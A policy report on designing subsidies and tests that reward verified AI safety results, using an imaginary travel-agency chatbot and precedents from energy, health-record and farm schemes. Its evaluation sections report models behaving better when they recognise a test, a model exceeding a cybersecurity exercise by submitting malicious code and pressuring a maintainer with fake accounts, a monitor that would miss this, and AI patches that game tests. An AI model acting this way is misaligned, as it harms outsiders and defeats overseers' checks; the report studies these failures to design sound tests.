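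Choosing the auditor at random from a list of accredited and suitably qualified bodies is simple and hard to manipulate. But it may prevent a firm from having one auditor check AI and information security together, which the rules allow and which saves time. Auditors also need time to understand a client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this is costly, so one appointment for the three-year certification cycle seems reasonable. A ministry that wants to announce large numbers of certificates should leave the appointments to another body.

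The larger the penalty, the fewer back-checks the funder needs. Suppose an auditor gains *g* from passing a firm that should fail, the funder back-checks a share *q* of audits, and a back-check detects a false pass with probability *d*. The auditor loses money on average by passing the firm if the penalty is greater than *g* / (*q* × *d*). The table assumes that back-checks detect 80 per cent of false passes. In the middle column, the auditor would lose $7,000 in surveillance fees by failing the firm. In the last column, the funder replaces any client that fails, so the auditor gains only the $3,000 it saves by skipping two days of work.

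| Share of audits back-checked | Penalty needed if a fail loses the client | Penalty needed if the funder replaces the client |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $175,000 | $75,000 |
| 10% | $87,500 | $37,500 |
| 20% | $43,750 | $18,750 |
| 50% | $17,500 | $7,500 |

These penalties are large compared with a $10,000 audit fee, so withholding the fee would rarely be enough. Excluding the auditor from future subsidised work is a stronger penalty. If the auditor expects 30 more subsidised audits at a profit of $2,000 each, exclusion costs it $60,000, which is enough at a 20 per cent back-check rate in both columns. An auditor that expects only five more would lose $10,000, and the funder would have to back-check nearly 40 per cent of its audits, even when the funder replaces failed clients. At $1,500 a day, a two-day back-check costs $3,000, which is $600 per certified firm at a 20 per cent rate and $1,200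 at 40 per cent.

The calculation leaves out bribes, which would raise *g*, and the auditor's conscience, which would lower it. It also treats each audit separately. At the 20 per cent rate, an auditor that wrongly passes ten firms has an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once, so back-checks are better at detecting repeated leniency than a single lenient audit.

Excluding an auditor over a single honest disagreement is too harsh, especially if the firm updated its software between the two visits. A funder could follow Gujarat in paying less accurate auditors less, and exclude only those who invent evidence or repeatedly pass firms that should fail. It should also penalise auditors who wrongly fail careful firms, or they will protect themselves by failing every doubtful case. Pyeongtaek's five-year ban is a useful precedent for dealing with firms that submit false records.

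Small schemes will struggle to apply graded pay. With 20 firms and a 20 per cent back-check rate, a ministry gets four back-checks, too few to rank auditors by accuracy. It could check every firm in the first year or share back-checkers with other agencies. The back-checkers should not compete for the same certification work. Gujarat used colleges that never audited the plants in the study, and a university laboratory could back-check AI audits if its staff have no consulting contracts with the firms they test.

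## Which AI safety results can be verified

A back-checker can only repeat a defined measurement, so a ministry paying for safety must choose what to measure. It could ask for anything from a policy document, which an official can read in an hour, to a fall in harm, which may take years to detect. Stronger evidence generally costs more and arrives later, and incident counts are often too noisy to be a fair measure of a single small firm.

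Cedar is an imaginary travel agency with 60 staff. Its chatbot looks up bookings and explains refunds in 20,000 customer conversations a month. The underlying language model comes from a large developer. Cedar added the instructions, the link to its booking system and an identity check. The chatbot could wrongly tell a customer that no refund is due, or show someone a stranger's booking.

### Five kinds of evidence

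The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest. The costs are rough estimates based on the auditor rate of $1,500 a day used earlier, and specialist testers may charge more.

| Evidence | Example at Cedar | Cost to check | Easiest way to game it | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A rule that the chatbot must confirm identity before it discusses a booking | An hour, $200 | Buy a template | Same day |
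| A control is in place | The identity check is switched on | Half a day, $750 | Switch it on for the visit | Same day |
| The control works when tried | A tester fails in 50 attempts to see a stranger's booking | Two days, $3,000 | Prepare for the expected attempts | Within a week |
| The system passes an independent test | Almost no wrong answers in 299 new conversations | Nine days, $13,500 | Choose an easy scope, or tune the system to known questions | About a month |
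| Harm in use falls | Fewer customers wrongly lose refunds | Seven days per sample of conversations, $11,000 | Lose the complaints | Months for common errors, years for rare ones |

Birch could supply the document and probably the control. The document has some use because it gives a tester a rule to test. But a control can be switched on and still fail. For example, Cedar's identity check might ask for a surname and a travel date, which a customer's former partner would know. A tester who pretended to be the former partner would get access to the booking, a failure that someone inspecting the settings would miss.

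In an independent test, an outsider chooses the questions and tests the whole system. For Singapore's sandbox, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation suggest starting with four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts written to manipulate the system. All four apply to Cedar, though a wrong answer about refunds probably matters more than a rude one.

The ministry's actual goal is only to reduce harm. A good test result predicts that customers will come to less harm, but nobody has checked that prediction for AI in the way that Canadian researchers compared audit scores with injuries.

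### How many trials a test needs

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 299 trials, this is just under 5 per cent. So if Cedar's chatbot makes no mistakes in 299 trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 50 successful trials of the identity check only show that it fails less than about 6 per cent of the time.

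A rule that allows no failures can reject good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a tenth of the threshold failure rate, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A longer test can allow a few failures and give the same assurance.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 299 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 773 trials, up to three failures allowed |
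|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

At five minutes per conversation, the longer test takes about five more days and costs about $7,500 more. The extra time and money are probably worth it if a large grant depends on the result, because a careful firm may not apply if it expects to fail by bad luck.

The 95 per cent confidence applies only to the kind of input tested. If all 299 questions are polite, in English and about refunds, the result doesn't cover customers who write in Polish or fraudsters trying to get someone's address. A tester who splits the 299 trials evenly among the four Singaporean risks has about 75 for each, enough to show a failure rate below 4 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent for each risk takes 1,196 trials.

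The trials also have to be independent. Thirty questions reworded ten times each make 300 trials. But if the chatbot tends to get all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the test gives little more information than 30 trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

Even a true error rate of 1 per cent may be too high. If 1,000 of Cedar's monthly conversations concern refunds, that rate would allow ten customers a month to get a wrong answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often staff gave wrong answers before the chatbot arrived, which the ministry should find out before it sets a threshold.

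### Incident counts

Suppose that firms like Cedar have a serious incident, such as a leak of many customers' details, once every ten years on average. In a given year, 90 per cent of them will have no incident. If a subsidy halves the risk, 95 per cent will have none. A bonus for an incident-free year would therefore go to nearly every firm, and the few that missed it would mostly be unlucky.

A whole programme is easier to judge, but it has to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 incidents per firm per year, with the usual 5 per cent significance test, each group needs

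(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 + 0.05) / (0.1 − 0.05)² ≈ 470 firm-years.

To detect a halving of incidents, a ministry could observe 470 subsidised and 470 unsubsidised firms for one year, or 100 of each for nearly five years. It would expect about 47 incidents in the unsubsidised group and 24 in the subsidised group. Detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 2,200 firm-years in each group.

Common errors are much easier to count. A reviewer could draw a random sample of Cedar's real conversations, compare each answer with the refund terms, and do the same six months later. If the share of wrong answers falls from 4 to 2 per cent, samples of about 1,140 conversations each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Cedar has that many conversations in two days. At three minutes per conversation, each sample would take about 57 hours to review, though a language model could do some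 of the grading if people check it.

This measures real use without waiting for a disaster. It requires full logs and permission to read them. A reviewer must also draw the sample, because Cedar would be tempted to leave out conversations that made it look bad. A fall in small errors may be weak evidence that a large leak is less likely, since the leak could have a different cause.

### Known tests and easy scopes

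If Cedar knows the test questions in advance, it can write the right answers into the chatbot's instructions. Even without meaning to cheat, an engineer who fixes every failure on a published list will raise the score on that list faster than the quality of other answers. The tester can measure this by mixing published questions with new ones. If the chatbot fails none of 200 published questions but 14 of 200 new ones of similar difficulty, the published score overstates its reliability. Writing new questions for each test costs money, but questions a firm has already seen are little use for deciding whether it gets paid.

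Cedar could more easily game the test by choosing what gets tested. It could submit a second chatbot that only gives opening hours, or turn off access to bookings during the test. To prevent this, the tester could match the mix of topics in a month of real conversations and add rare, dangerous requests that may not have come up that month. The report should also record the version of the system, because a developer can update the underlying model without Cedar changing anything, so a result from March may not apply in June.

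### Incidents that nobody records

As with workplace injuries, many wrong answers at Cedar will go unreported, often because the customer does not know that the answer was wrong.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches, even when it wants to find its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of AI test runs, in which the company found three cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, a scale few small firms could match, and found no other incidents as severe.

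Paying for low incident counts would penalise voluntary reporting. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six voluntary reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. If a grant had depended on reporting no such behaviour, OpenAI would have had a reason to publish fewer reports.

Better reporting can also hide an improvement. If a subsidy halves incidents at Cedar but doubles the share that staff record, the recorded count stays the same. If every firm records only half of its incidents, the comparison above needs 940 firm-years in each group instead of 470.

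A tester can estimate how many complaints are missing from a firm's incident log by planting some. Suppose the tester, posing as a customer, makes 20 complaints about wrong answers and later finds 12 of them in Cedar's log. If real complaints are equally likely to be recorded and the log contains 30 of them, customers made about 50. With only 20 planted complaints, the true number could be from about 37 to 83, but the exercise still shows whether the reporting system works. A ministry could safely reward a firm for the share of planted complaints it records, but not for the number of complaints in its log.

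### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score will overstate its safety.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

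Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute this fall to better behaviour, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A ministry that had paid for the reduction would not know whether the models' behaviour had improved.

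The bias can also run the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The researchers also restarted the original task with extra evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 usually said an attack would harm someone when they asked it directly, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed with the full set of added evidence. Asking a chatbot what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. These results concern hard cybersecurity tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other work, such as answering questions about refunds.

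Results for smaller, openly available models are less dramatic. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 such models could distinguish test conversations from real ones better than chance. In a separate experiment, 35 models complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13 per cent. The researchers conclude that test scores are an optimistic upper bound on safety. But telling the models that the situation was real cut compliance further, to 12 per cent, which does not fit the idea that models behave well only when tested. The wording of a prompt seems to matter whether or not it mentions a test.

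Testers cannot rely on a model's answers to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and ordinary conversation, but that at least 94 per cent of the models' answers showed no sign of awareness. Some of the internal difference may reflect the format of the questions, as maths problems look unlike everyday chat. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's conduct because its output so often included statements that it was being tested. The size of the problem is unsettled, however, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on what reasoning models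 did.

It should be smaller for Cedar than for a laboratory that tests for sabotage. A tester can use the public chat window like any customer, spread the questions over several weeks, and base them on real conversations with the names changed. Cedar would need to set up some dummy bookings without telling the engineers which they are. If the chatbot does much better in an announced test than in the disguised one, the ministry should use the disguised result.

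### Faults found and faults fixed

A firm can do a lot of safety work without making anyone much safer. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's models to find security flaws in widely used software. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| What one could count | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
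| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

(More than half of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review, so each row is not simply a part of the one above.)

A funder that paid $100 for each possible flaw would have spent $3.8 million, or about $6,000 per known patch. The number of possible flaws can also grow quickly while the number of fixes barely rises. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings rose by 11,813, and findings marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers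 Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger had another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

Maintainers had fixed 4 per cent of reported flaws according to the ledger and 12 per cent according to the dashboard, for the same project on the same date. A contract that paid per fix would have to specify which record to use.

The criticism of Glasswing is partly unfair. Outsiders can see only its work on open-source software, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly fix flaws in their own products. Patches also take time, and the people who write them do not work for Anthropic. Anthropic calls the patch count a more reliable measure than the count of confirmed flaws, but a lagging one. People are the main constraint, and in October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding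 service for open-source software* (2026) explained that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

Counts of activity are also easy to inflate, even by accident. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the November totals were lower than October's because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

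Even a patch that passes its tests may not fix the flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious flaws. The models often added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place, and sometimes changed how the software behaved. Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

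Cedar could inflate its own figures in the same way by logging 500 wordings of one wrong answer as 500 faults. A funder gets more for its money by paying when a tester uses new questions to confirm that the fault is gone. Cedar cannot repair its supplier's model, but it can block a type of question or pass it to staff. Either would count as a fix if customers then get the right answer.

### Developers of the most advanced models

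Most of Cedar's possible failures are limited and show up in its logs, so it can compensate the customer and improve after a mistake. The developers of the most advanced models also face risks where the first failure could be a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, that gives 50 developer-years, and the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials) gives an upper limit of 3/50 with 95 per cent confidence. The risk could therefore be as high as 6 per cent per developer per year, which nobody would consider safe. Models also change so much in five years that the early record may not apply to later ones.

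Evidence about these developers therefore has to come from earlier stages: what a model can do, whether its safeguards withstand a skilled attack, how well the company protects the model from theft, and what happens in near misses like the July incident. The most important evidence is whether a control works when tested. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An auditor who confirmed only that the company had a monitor would not have found this weakness.

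Paying developers for passing such tests would be a mistake. A developer that knows more about its model than any tester has many ways to get a good score, and evaluation awareness may raise the score without anyone intending it. These companies also don't need a grant meant for small firms. Public money would do more good paying for independent testers and their access to models, without rewarding the developer for a good result.

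### Measures fit for payment now

A ministry can already pay deployers like Cedar when a control withstands an outsider's attempts to defeat it, or when the whole system passes an independent test on new questions, with the number of trials and permitted failures fixed beforehand. Both measures suit narrow risks with a clear right answer, such as whether the chatbot shows a user someone else's booking or misstates a refund. They are much less suitable for judgements such as whether its tone is manipulative.

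The error rate in sampled conversations is nearly ready to use, and for a small firm it is the best available measure of harm while a system is in use. A ministry should try it with modest sums first, because customers' privacy, incomplete logs and seasonal changes in what people ask could cause problems. The ministry could also pay a small amount for a reporting system that catches most of the complaints planted to test it.

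Firms should need documents and installed controls to enter the scheme, but should not be paid for having them. Payments also should not depend on scores on published questions or the number of tests run or faults found, because these are too easy to inflate. Serious incidents are too rare at any single firm to be a basis for rewards or penalties, though a firm that hides one should be penalised. The ministry should still collect incident reports from every firm, subsidised or not, because data from several hundred firms could eventually show whether passing the tests makes customers safer.

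## Tying payment to verified results

If a ministry pays firms too little for passing an independent test, they will still find it cheaper to produce documents and hope to pass. The right amount depends heavily on how often a firm that has changed nothing would pass.

### How large the payment must be

Let *C* be the cost of implementing the standard substantively, on top of the audit fee, and *V* the firm's own gain from doing so, for instance through fewer complaints. A substantive firm passes the outcome test with probability *p*, and a symbolic firm with probability *q*, the test's false pass rate. The ministry pays *S* for a pass. Both kinds of firm also pay the audit fee, hold the certificate and receive any subsidy for it. If *A* is the net value of all that, their expected gains are:

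- substantive firm: *A* + *pS* + *V* − *C*
- symbolic firm: *A* + *qS*

A firm therefore does at least as well by changing its practice when

(*p* − *q*)*S* + *V* ≥ *C*.

*A* appears in both gains, so it cancels out. A payment for the certificate can persuade a firm to join a scheme, but it does not affect what the firm does after joining.

Suppose the audit fee is £12,000, the certificate is worth £5,000 to the firm in extra business, *C* is £30,000, *V* is £12,000 and *p* is 0.9. With a £9,000 certificate subsidy and no payment for results, a symbolic firm gains £2,000. A substantive firm gets the same £2,000 and the £12,000 benefit but spends £30,000, so it loses £16,000. Raising the certificate subsidy to £30,000 would make both options profitable, but the symbolic one would still earn £18,000 more.

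To close that gap, *S* must be at least £18,000 / (*p* − *q*). The firm must also be willing to join. Without public money, joining and doing the work would leave it £25,000 worse off, so the ministry has to pay at least that much on average. If the payment for passing is not enough, the ministry can add an upfront payment.

| False pass rate (*q*) | Payment for passing | Extra payment up front | Expected outlay per firm |
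|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £21,200 | £5,900 | £25,000 |
| 25% | £27,700 | £100 | £25,000 |
| 30% | £30,000 | None | £27,000 |
| 50% | £45,000 | None | £40,500 |
| 70% | £90,000 | None | £81,000 |

Cutting the false pass rate from 50 to 30 per cent saves £13,500 per firm, but cutting it from 30 to 5 per cent saves only £2,000. Based on these savings alone, the ministry should pay no more than £2,000 per firm for the second improvement. If a symbolic firm's system fails in 1 per cent of trials, that improvement takes about 300 trials instead of 120, or two more days of testing. At £1,150 a day, roughly the $1,500 used earlier, the extra testing costs £2,300, about as much as it saves.

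The certificate subsidy cancels out completely only if symbolic firms are as likely to be certified as substantive ones. If auditors turn away a fifth of symbolic firms, each has a one-in-five chance of losing the £9,000 subsidy and the £5,000 in business. That expected loss of £2,800 gives symbolic firms a reason to change, but it is much smaller than the £18,000 gap.

Real firms also differ in their costs. At a 5 per cent false pass rate, a payment of £21,200 is enough for any firm whose *C* exceeds its *V* by up to £18,000. It is too small for a firm with a much larger gap, and it is wasted on one that would have done the work without it.

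### Cash and luck

Small firms may be unable to wait for the subsidy. In the example, a substantive firm spends £42,000 before it takes the test, and then has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the subsidy is a single £30,000 payment for passing, a firm that does everything right but still fails ends up £25,000 worse off.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a way to compare such risks. In its model, a worker receives a fixed amount plus a bonus rate multiplied by measured performance. The fixed amount only divides the gains between worker and employer, much as the certificate subsidy does here. The bonus changes behaviour but exposes the worker to luck, and the cost of that risk rises with the square of the bonus rate. By that measure, the cost of risk is about twice as high for a £30,000 payment as for a £21,200 one, which is another reason to want a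 better test.

Paying part of the subsidy up front helps firms with cash flow and partly protects them against bad luck, provided the ministry adds the advance to *S* instead of taking it out of *S*. Suppose the false pass rate is 30 per cent and the ministry turns £10,000 of the £30,000 into an advance. Changing practice then raises the firm's expected payment by only £12,000, less than the £18,000 it costs. The firm does better to take the advance and comply only symbolically, for an expected profit of £9,000. An advance that the firm must repay if it fails keeps the full incentive but helps only with cash flow. Pyeongtaek's grant, which is paid half in advance and can be recovered by the agency, works this way.

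A free retest also makes substantive firms less likely to fail through bad luck, though its effect on incentives depends on the quality of the test. If each attempt is independent, a second one raises a substantive firm's chance of passing from 90 to 99 per cent. If a symbolic firm has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt, the retest raises its overall chance to just under 10 per cent, and the necessary payment falls slightly, to £20,200. If it has a 30 per cent chance each time, its overall chance rises to 51 per cent and the necessary payment rises to £37,500. A ministry should offer retests only when symbolic firms rarely pass the first time.

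Paying a subsidy on completion does not guarantee good results. In *The Impact of Environmental Subsidies and Enforcement on Green Innovation*, subsidies paid this way had no significant effect on the number of green patents.

### Effort that shifts to the test

Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on work with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics fear will lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In the model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even when part of the work can be measured well.

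Cedar, the imaginary travel agency, could respond like those teachers. If the ministry pays for correct answers about refunds, Cedar's engineers may stop worrying about whether the chatbot pressures customers into buying insurance. Customers might then get better refund advice but be treated worse overall.

For risks that a tester can measure, a good remedy is to publish a list of them and pick one at random to test. Suppose there are four risks, each costing a quarter of the £18,000 to deal with. A firm that neglects one saves £4,500 but has a one in four chance that the tester picks that risk. If that happens, its chance of passing falls from 90 to 5 per cent. The payment needed to make neglect unprofitable is still £21,200, and the tester tests only one risk instead of four. The draw must stay secret until the test begins.

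This does not help with risks that nobody can test. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also restrict competing activities, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else. Cedar could put an employee with a fixed salary in charge of complaints and leave the test results to its engineers. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may also help, since it covers impact assessments and complaints that a test of refund answers would miss. Where the untestable harms are the most serious, the ministry should not pay for test results at all.

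### Easy cases

A payment for passing is most attractive to firms that would pass anyway. If half of the firms paid in the example already met the standard, the ministry would spend £50,000 for each firm that changed to meet it, which is no less than in the earlier example of a plain certificate subsidy.

The ministry could pay for improvement, for example £10,000 for each percentage point by which Cedar's rate of wrong answers falls. This would give Cedar a reason to inflate its starting rate, so the tester should measure that rate from conversations that took place before the ministry announced the scheme.

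If payment depends on improvement, as in Ontario's safety programme, firms that were already careful get nothing, and a firm can earn money by improving from very poor practices to poor ones. A sensible compromise is to exclude firms that already do well and pay the rest for reaching a fixed standard.

### Sweden's energy programme

Some governments have asked firms for more than a certificate. Sweden's programme for energy-intensive industry, known as PFE, began in 2005 and exempted companies for five years from a tax of €0.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity. In return, according to *Energy efficiency in energy-intensive industries* (Stenqvist and Nilsson, 2012), companies had two years to certify an energy management system, audit their energy use and list possible savings. They then had to carry out every listed measure that would pay for itself in under three years, and report the electricity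 saved. A company that broke the rules could lose its place and have to pay the waived tax for the whole period.

The Swedish Energy Agency added up the savings reported by 101 companies and got 1,450 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly 5 per cent of the participants' electricity use. Stenqvist and Nilsson estimate that the companies would have made 30 to 50 per cent of these savings without the programme. After a small deduction for double counting, they attribute 689 to 1,015 gigawatt-hours to the programme. This is well above their target of 375 gigawatt-hours, which they based on what the tax itself might have achieved.

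The Swedish National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency in industry* (2013) is much less favourable, finding it doubtful that the programme had improved efficiency significantly. Energy use in participating companies fell no more than in energy-intensive sectors outside the programme, and their electricity use per unit of production value hardly changed. The reported savings were the companies' own estimates, which the agency checked poorly. It was also unclear whether the agency could exclude a company for saving far too little.

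The auditors' criticism of the checks is convincing, although their comparison is crude because the two groups made different products, and they advise some caution about it themselves. Sweden had a certificate, a reporting duty and a severe clawback, but little independent measurement. A company that overstated its savings could pass almost as easily as one that had made them, so *p* − *q* was probably small. Repayment is a weak threat to a company that expects to pass.

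The tax relief came to about 750 million kronor (€75 million) over the five years, slightly more than the companies' costs, which the auditors put at 708 million. Yet the average measure paid for itself in under 18 months, so many companies would have profited from the work without any relief. They had probably overlooked these opportunities. Some said in interviews that the management system had made them question their routines. For improvements like these, it may be enough for an expert to point out the opportunity.

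The programme also reached few small users. The relief was worth €500,000 a year to a company that used 1,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but only €5,000 to one that used 10, and certification took staff time at both. Only 3 per cent of eligible companies using less than 100 gigawatt-hours joined, although those that did reported average savings of 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent among larger users. An AI scheme for small firms should therefore pay a fixed sum rather than one that grows with the firm's size.

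### American payments for electronic health records

In 2009 Congress approved payments to hospitals and clinicians that adopted electronic health records and put them to "meaningful use". A clinician who began in 2011 could receive $43,720 over five years from Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, in annual payments that fell from $18,000 to $1,960. To qualify, clinicians had to use the systems as well as buy them, for example by sending more than 40 per cent of eligible prescriptions electronically. They had to meet the requirements for 90 days in the first year and for the full year after that. From 2015, Medicare paid lower fees to clinicians who did not meet the requirements.

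The payments increased adoption. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports on a study that compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore added nearly eight points to the yearly rise.

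Checks on use were weaker, because clinicians reported their own compliance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) found that 14 of 100 randomly sampled paid clinicians had not met the requirements. It estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, or 12 per cent of the total. Twelve of the 14 could not produce supporting records, including six who could not show a security risk assessment. Some may have done the work and lost the file, but Medicare had no way to know. The inspectors recommended random checks and recovery of the money. The agency that runs Medicare preferred to audit the clinicians it considered risky, but the inspectors replied that such audits were missing errors like these.

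#### Whether the hospital systems were safer

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation, runs an independent test of what hospitals got for the money. Hospitals enter imaginary patients into their live record systems and then order drugs that would harm those patients. The score is the share of these dangerous orders that trigger a warning to the doctor. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average score rose from 54 per cent in 2009 to 66 per cent in 2018. By then almost all hospitals had adopted electronic records, but the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. The number of hospitals taking the test also grew from 157 to 1,812, so part of the rise may be due to a different mix of hospitals.

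Higher scores seem to be associated with less actual harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5 per cent increase in score.

The government's certification scheme mostly tested products before hospitals installed them. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that its checks after installation were never effective. They gave the Leapfrog test to a widely used drug-safety product with every warning switched on, and it scored 94 per cent. The 358 hospitals using it averaged between 61 and 69 per cent, depending on the year, and individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24 to 100 per cent. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation.

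Two of the researchers work for the product's maker, which would presumably rather blame hospitals' settings than its software. A product with every warning on will also do well in a test of warnings, but a hospital may switch some off because doctors ignore constant alerts. Still, results varied widely among users of the same product, which shows why a ministry should test the version of Cedar's chatbot that customers use rather than rely on a good score for the underlying language model.

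Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, used Leapfrog's results to compare hospitals just above and just below 50 per cent, the score needed for the best public rating in 2017. Over the next year, those just below improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 17 points. A poor public rating may therefore prompt repairs without any payment.

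The extra improvement was statistically significant only for basic warnings, such as those about allergies, which are probably easier to switch on. This could reflect the shift in effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom predict, but the estimate for advanced warnings was nearly as large and far less precise, so the study cannot establish whether effort shifted.

To prevent cheating, Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of questions and six hours to finish. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on them. A tester of AI systems could likewise include ordinary requests, to catch a chatbot that would otherwise pass by refusing everything.

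### Farmers paid for wildlife

Conventional environmental schemes pay farmers for prescribed actions, such as sowing a certain seed mix. Natural England's *Pilot Results-Based Payment Approaches for Agri-environment schemes* describes an alternative that ran from 2016 to 2018. Farmers in Wensleydale looked after hay meadows and nesting sites for wading birds, and others in Norfolk and Suffolk grew plots of food for winter birds and pollinators. They could manage the land as they liked, and their yearly payment depended on the results.

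In a pilot results-based scheme in England, farmers scored their own plots and independent assessors checked a sample. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Pilot environmental scheme delivers in England* reports that every type of plot scored better than control plots under a conventional scheme, and that winter bird food scored 43 per cent higher. This is promising, but only 34 farmers took part, and people who volunteer for payment by results probably expect to do well. The OECD's *Making agri-environmental payments more cost effective* also favours results-based schemes, based on simulations of nitrogen runoff from farms.

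Farmers can walk into a field in June, see which plants have failed and do something about it, but Cedar's managers might not know that the chatbot is giving wrong answers until a tester tells them. A results-based AI scheme should therefore give firms a test report well before the test that determines payment.

### Other rewards

The same equation applies to rewards other than grants. The table shows roughly what it would take for each to match a £21,200 payment for passing a test.

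| Reward | Size needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent off insurance premiums | Premiums of about £70,000 a year for three years | Few small firms pay nearly that much |
| Preference in public purchasing | Four or five bids, if each contract would bring a £50,000 profit and preference adds 10 points to the chance of winning | No use to firms that do not sell to the state |
| Deposit that a firm loses after a serious incident | About £360,000, held for a year | Firms cannot afford it and have a reason to hide incidents |
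| Free testing | Cannot match it, since it adds no reward for passing | Enough only if the firm gains from fixing what the test finds |

Insurance rebates and purchasing preference can continue for years without new grants, but they have to depend on the test. If a public buyer gives preference to any certified supplier, the preference becomes part of *A* and cancels out, as a certificate subsidy does.

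In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a paper mainly about making AI use less computing power, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) briefly propose that developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. They cite Michigan's bottle deposits, where people returned 95 per cent of bottles after a year.

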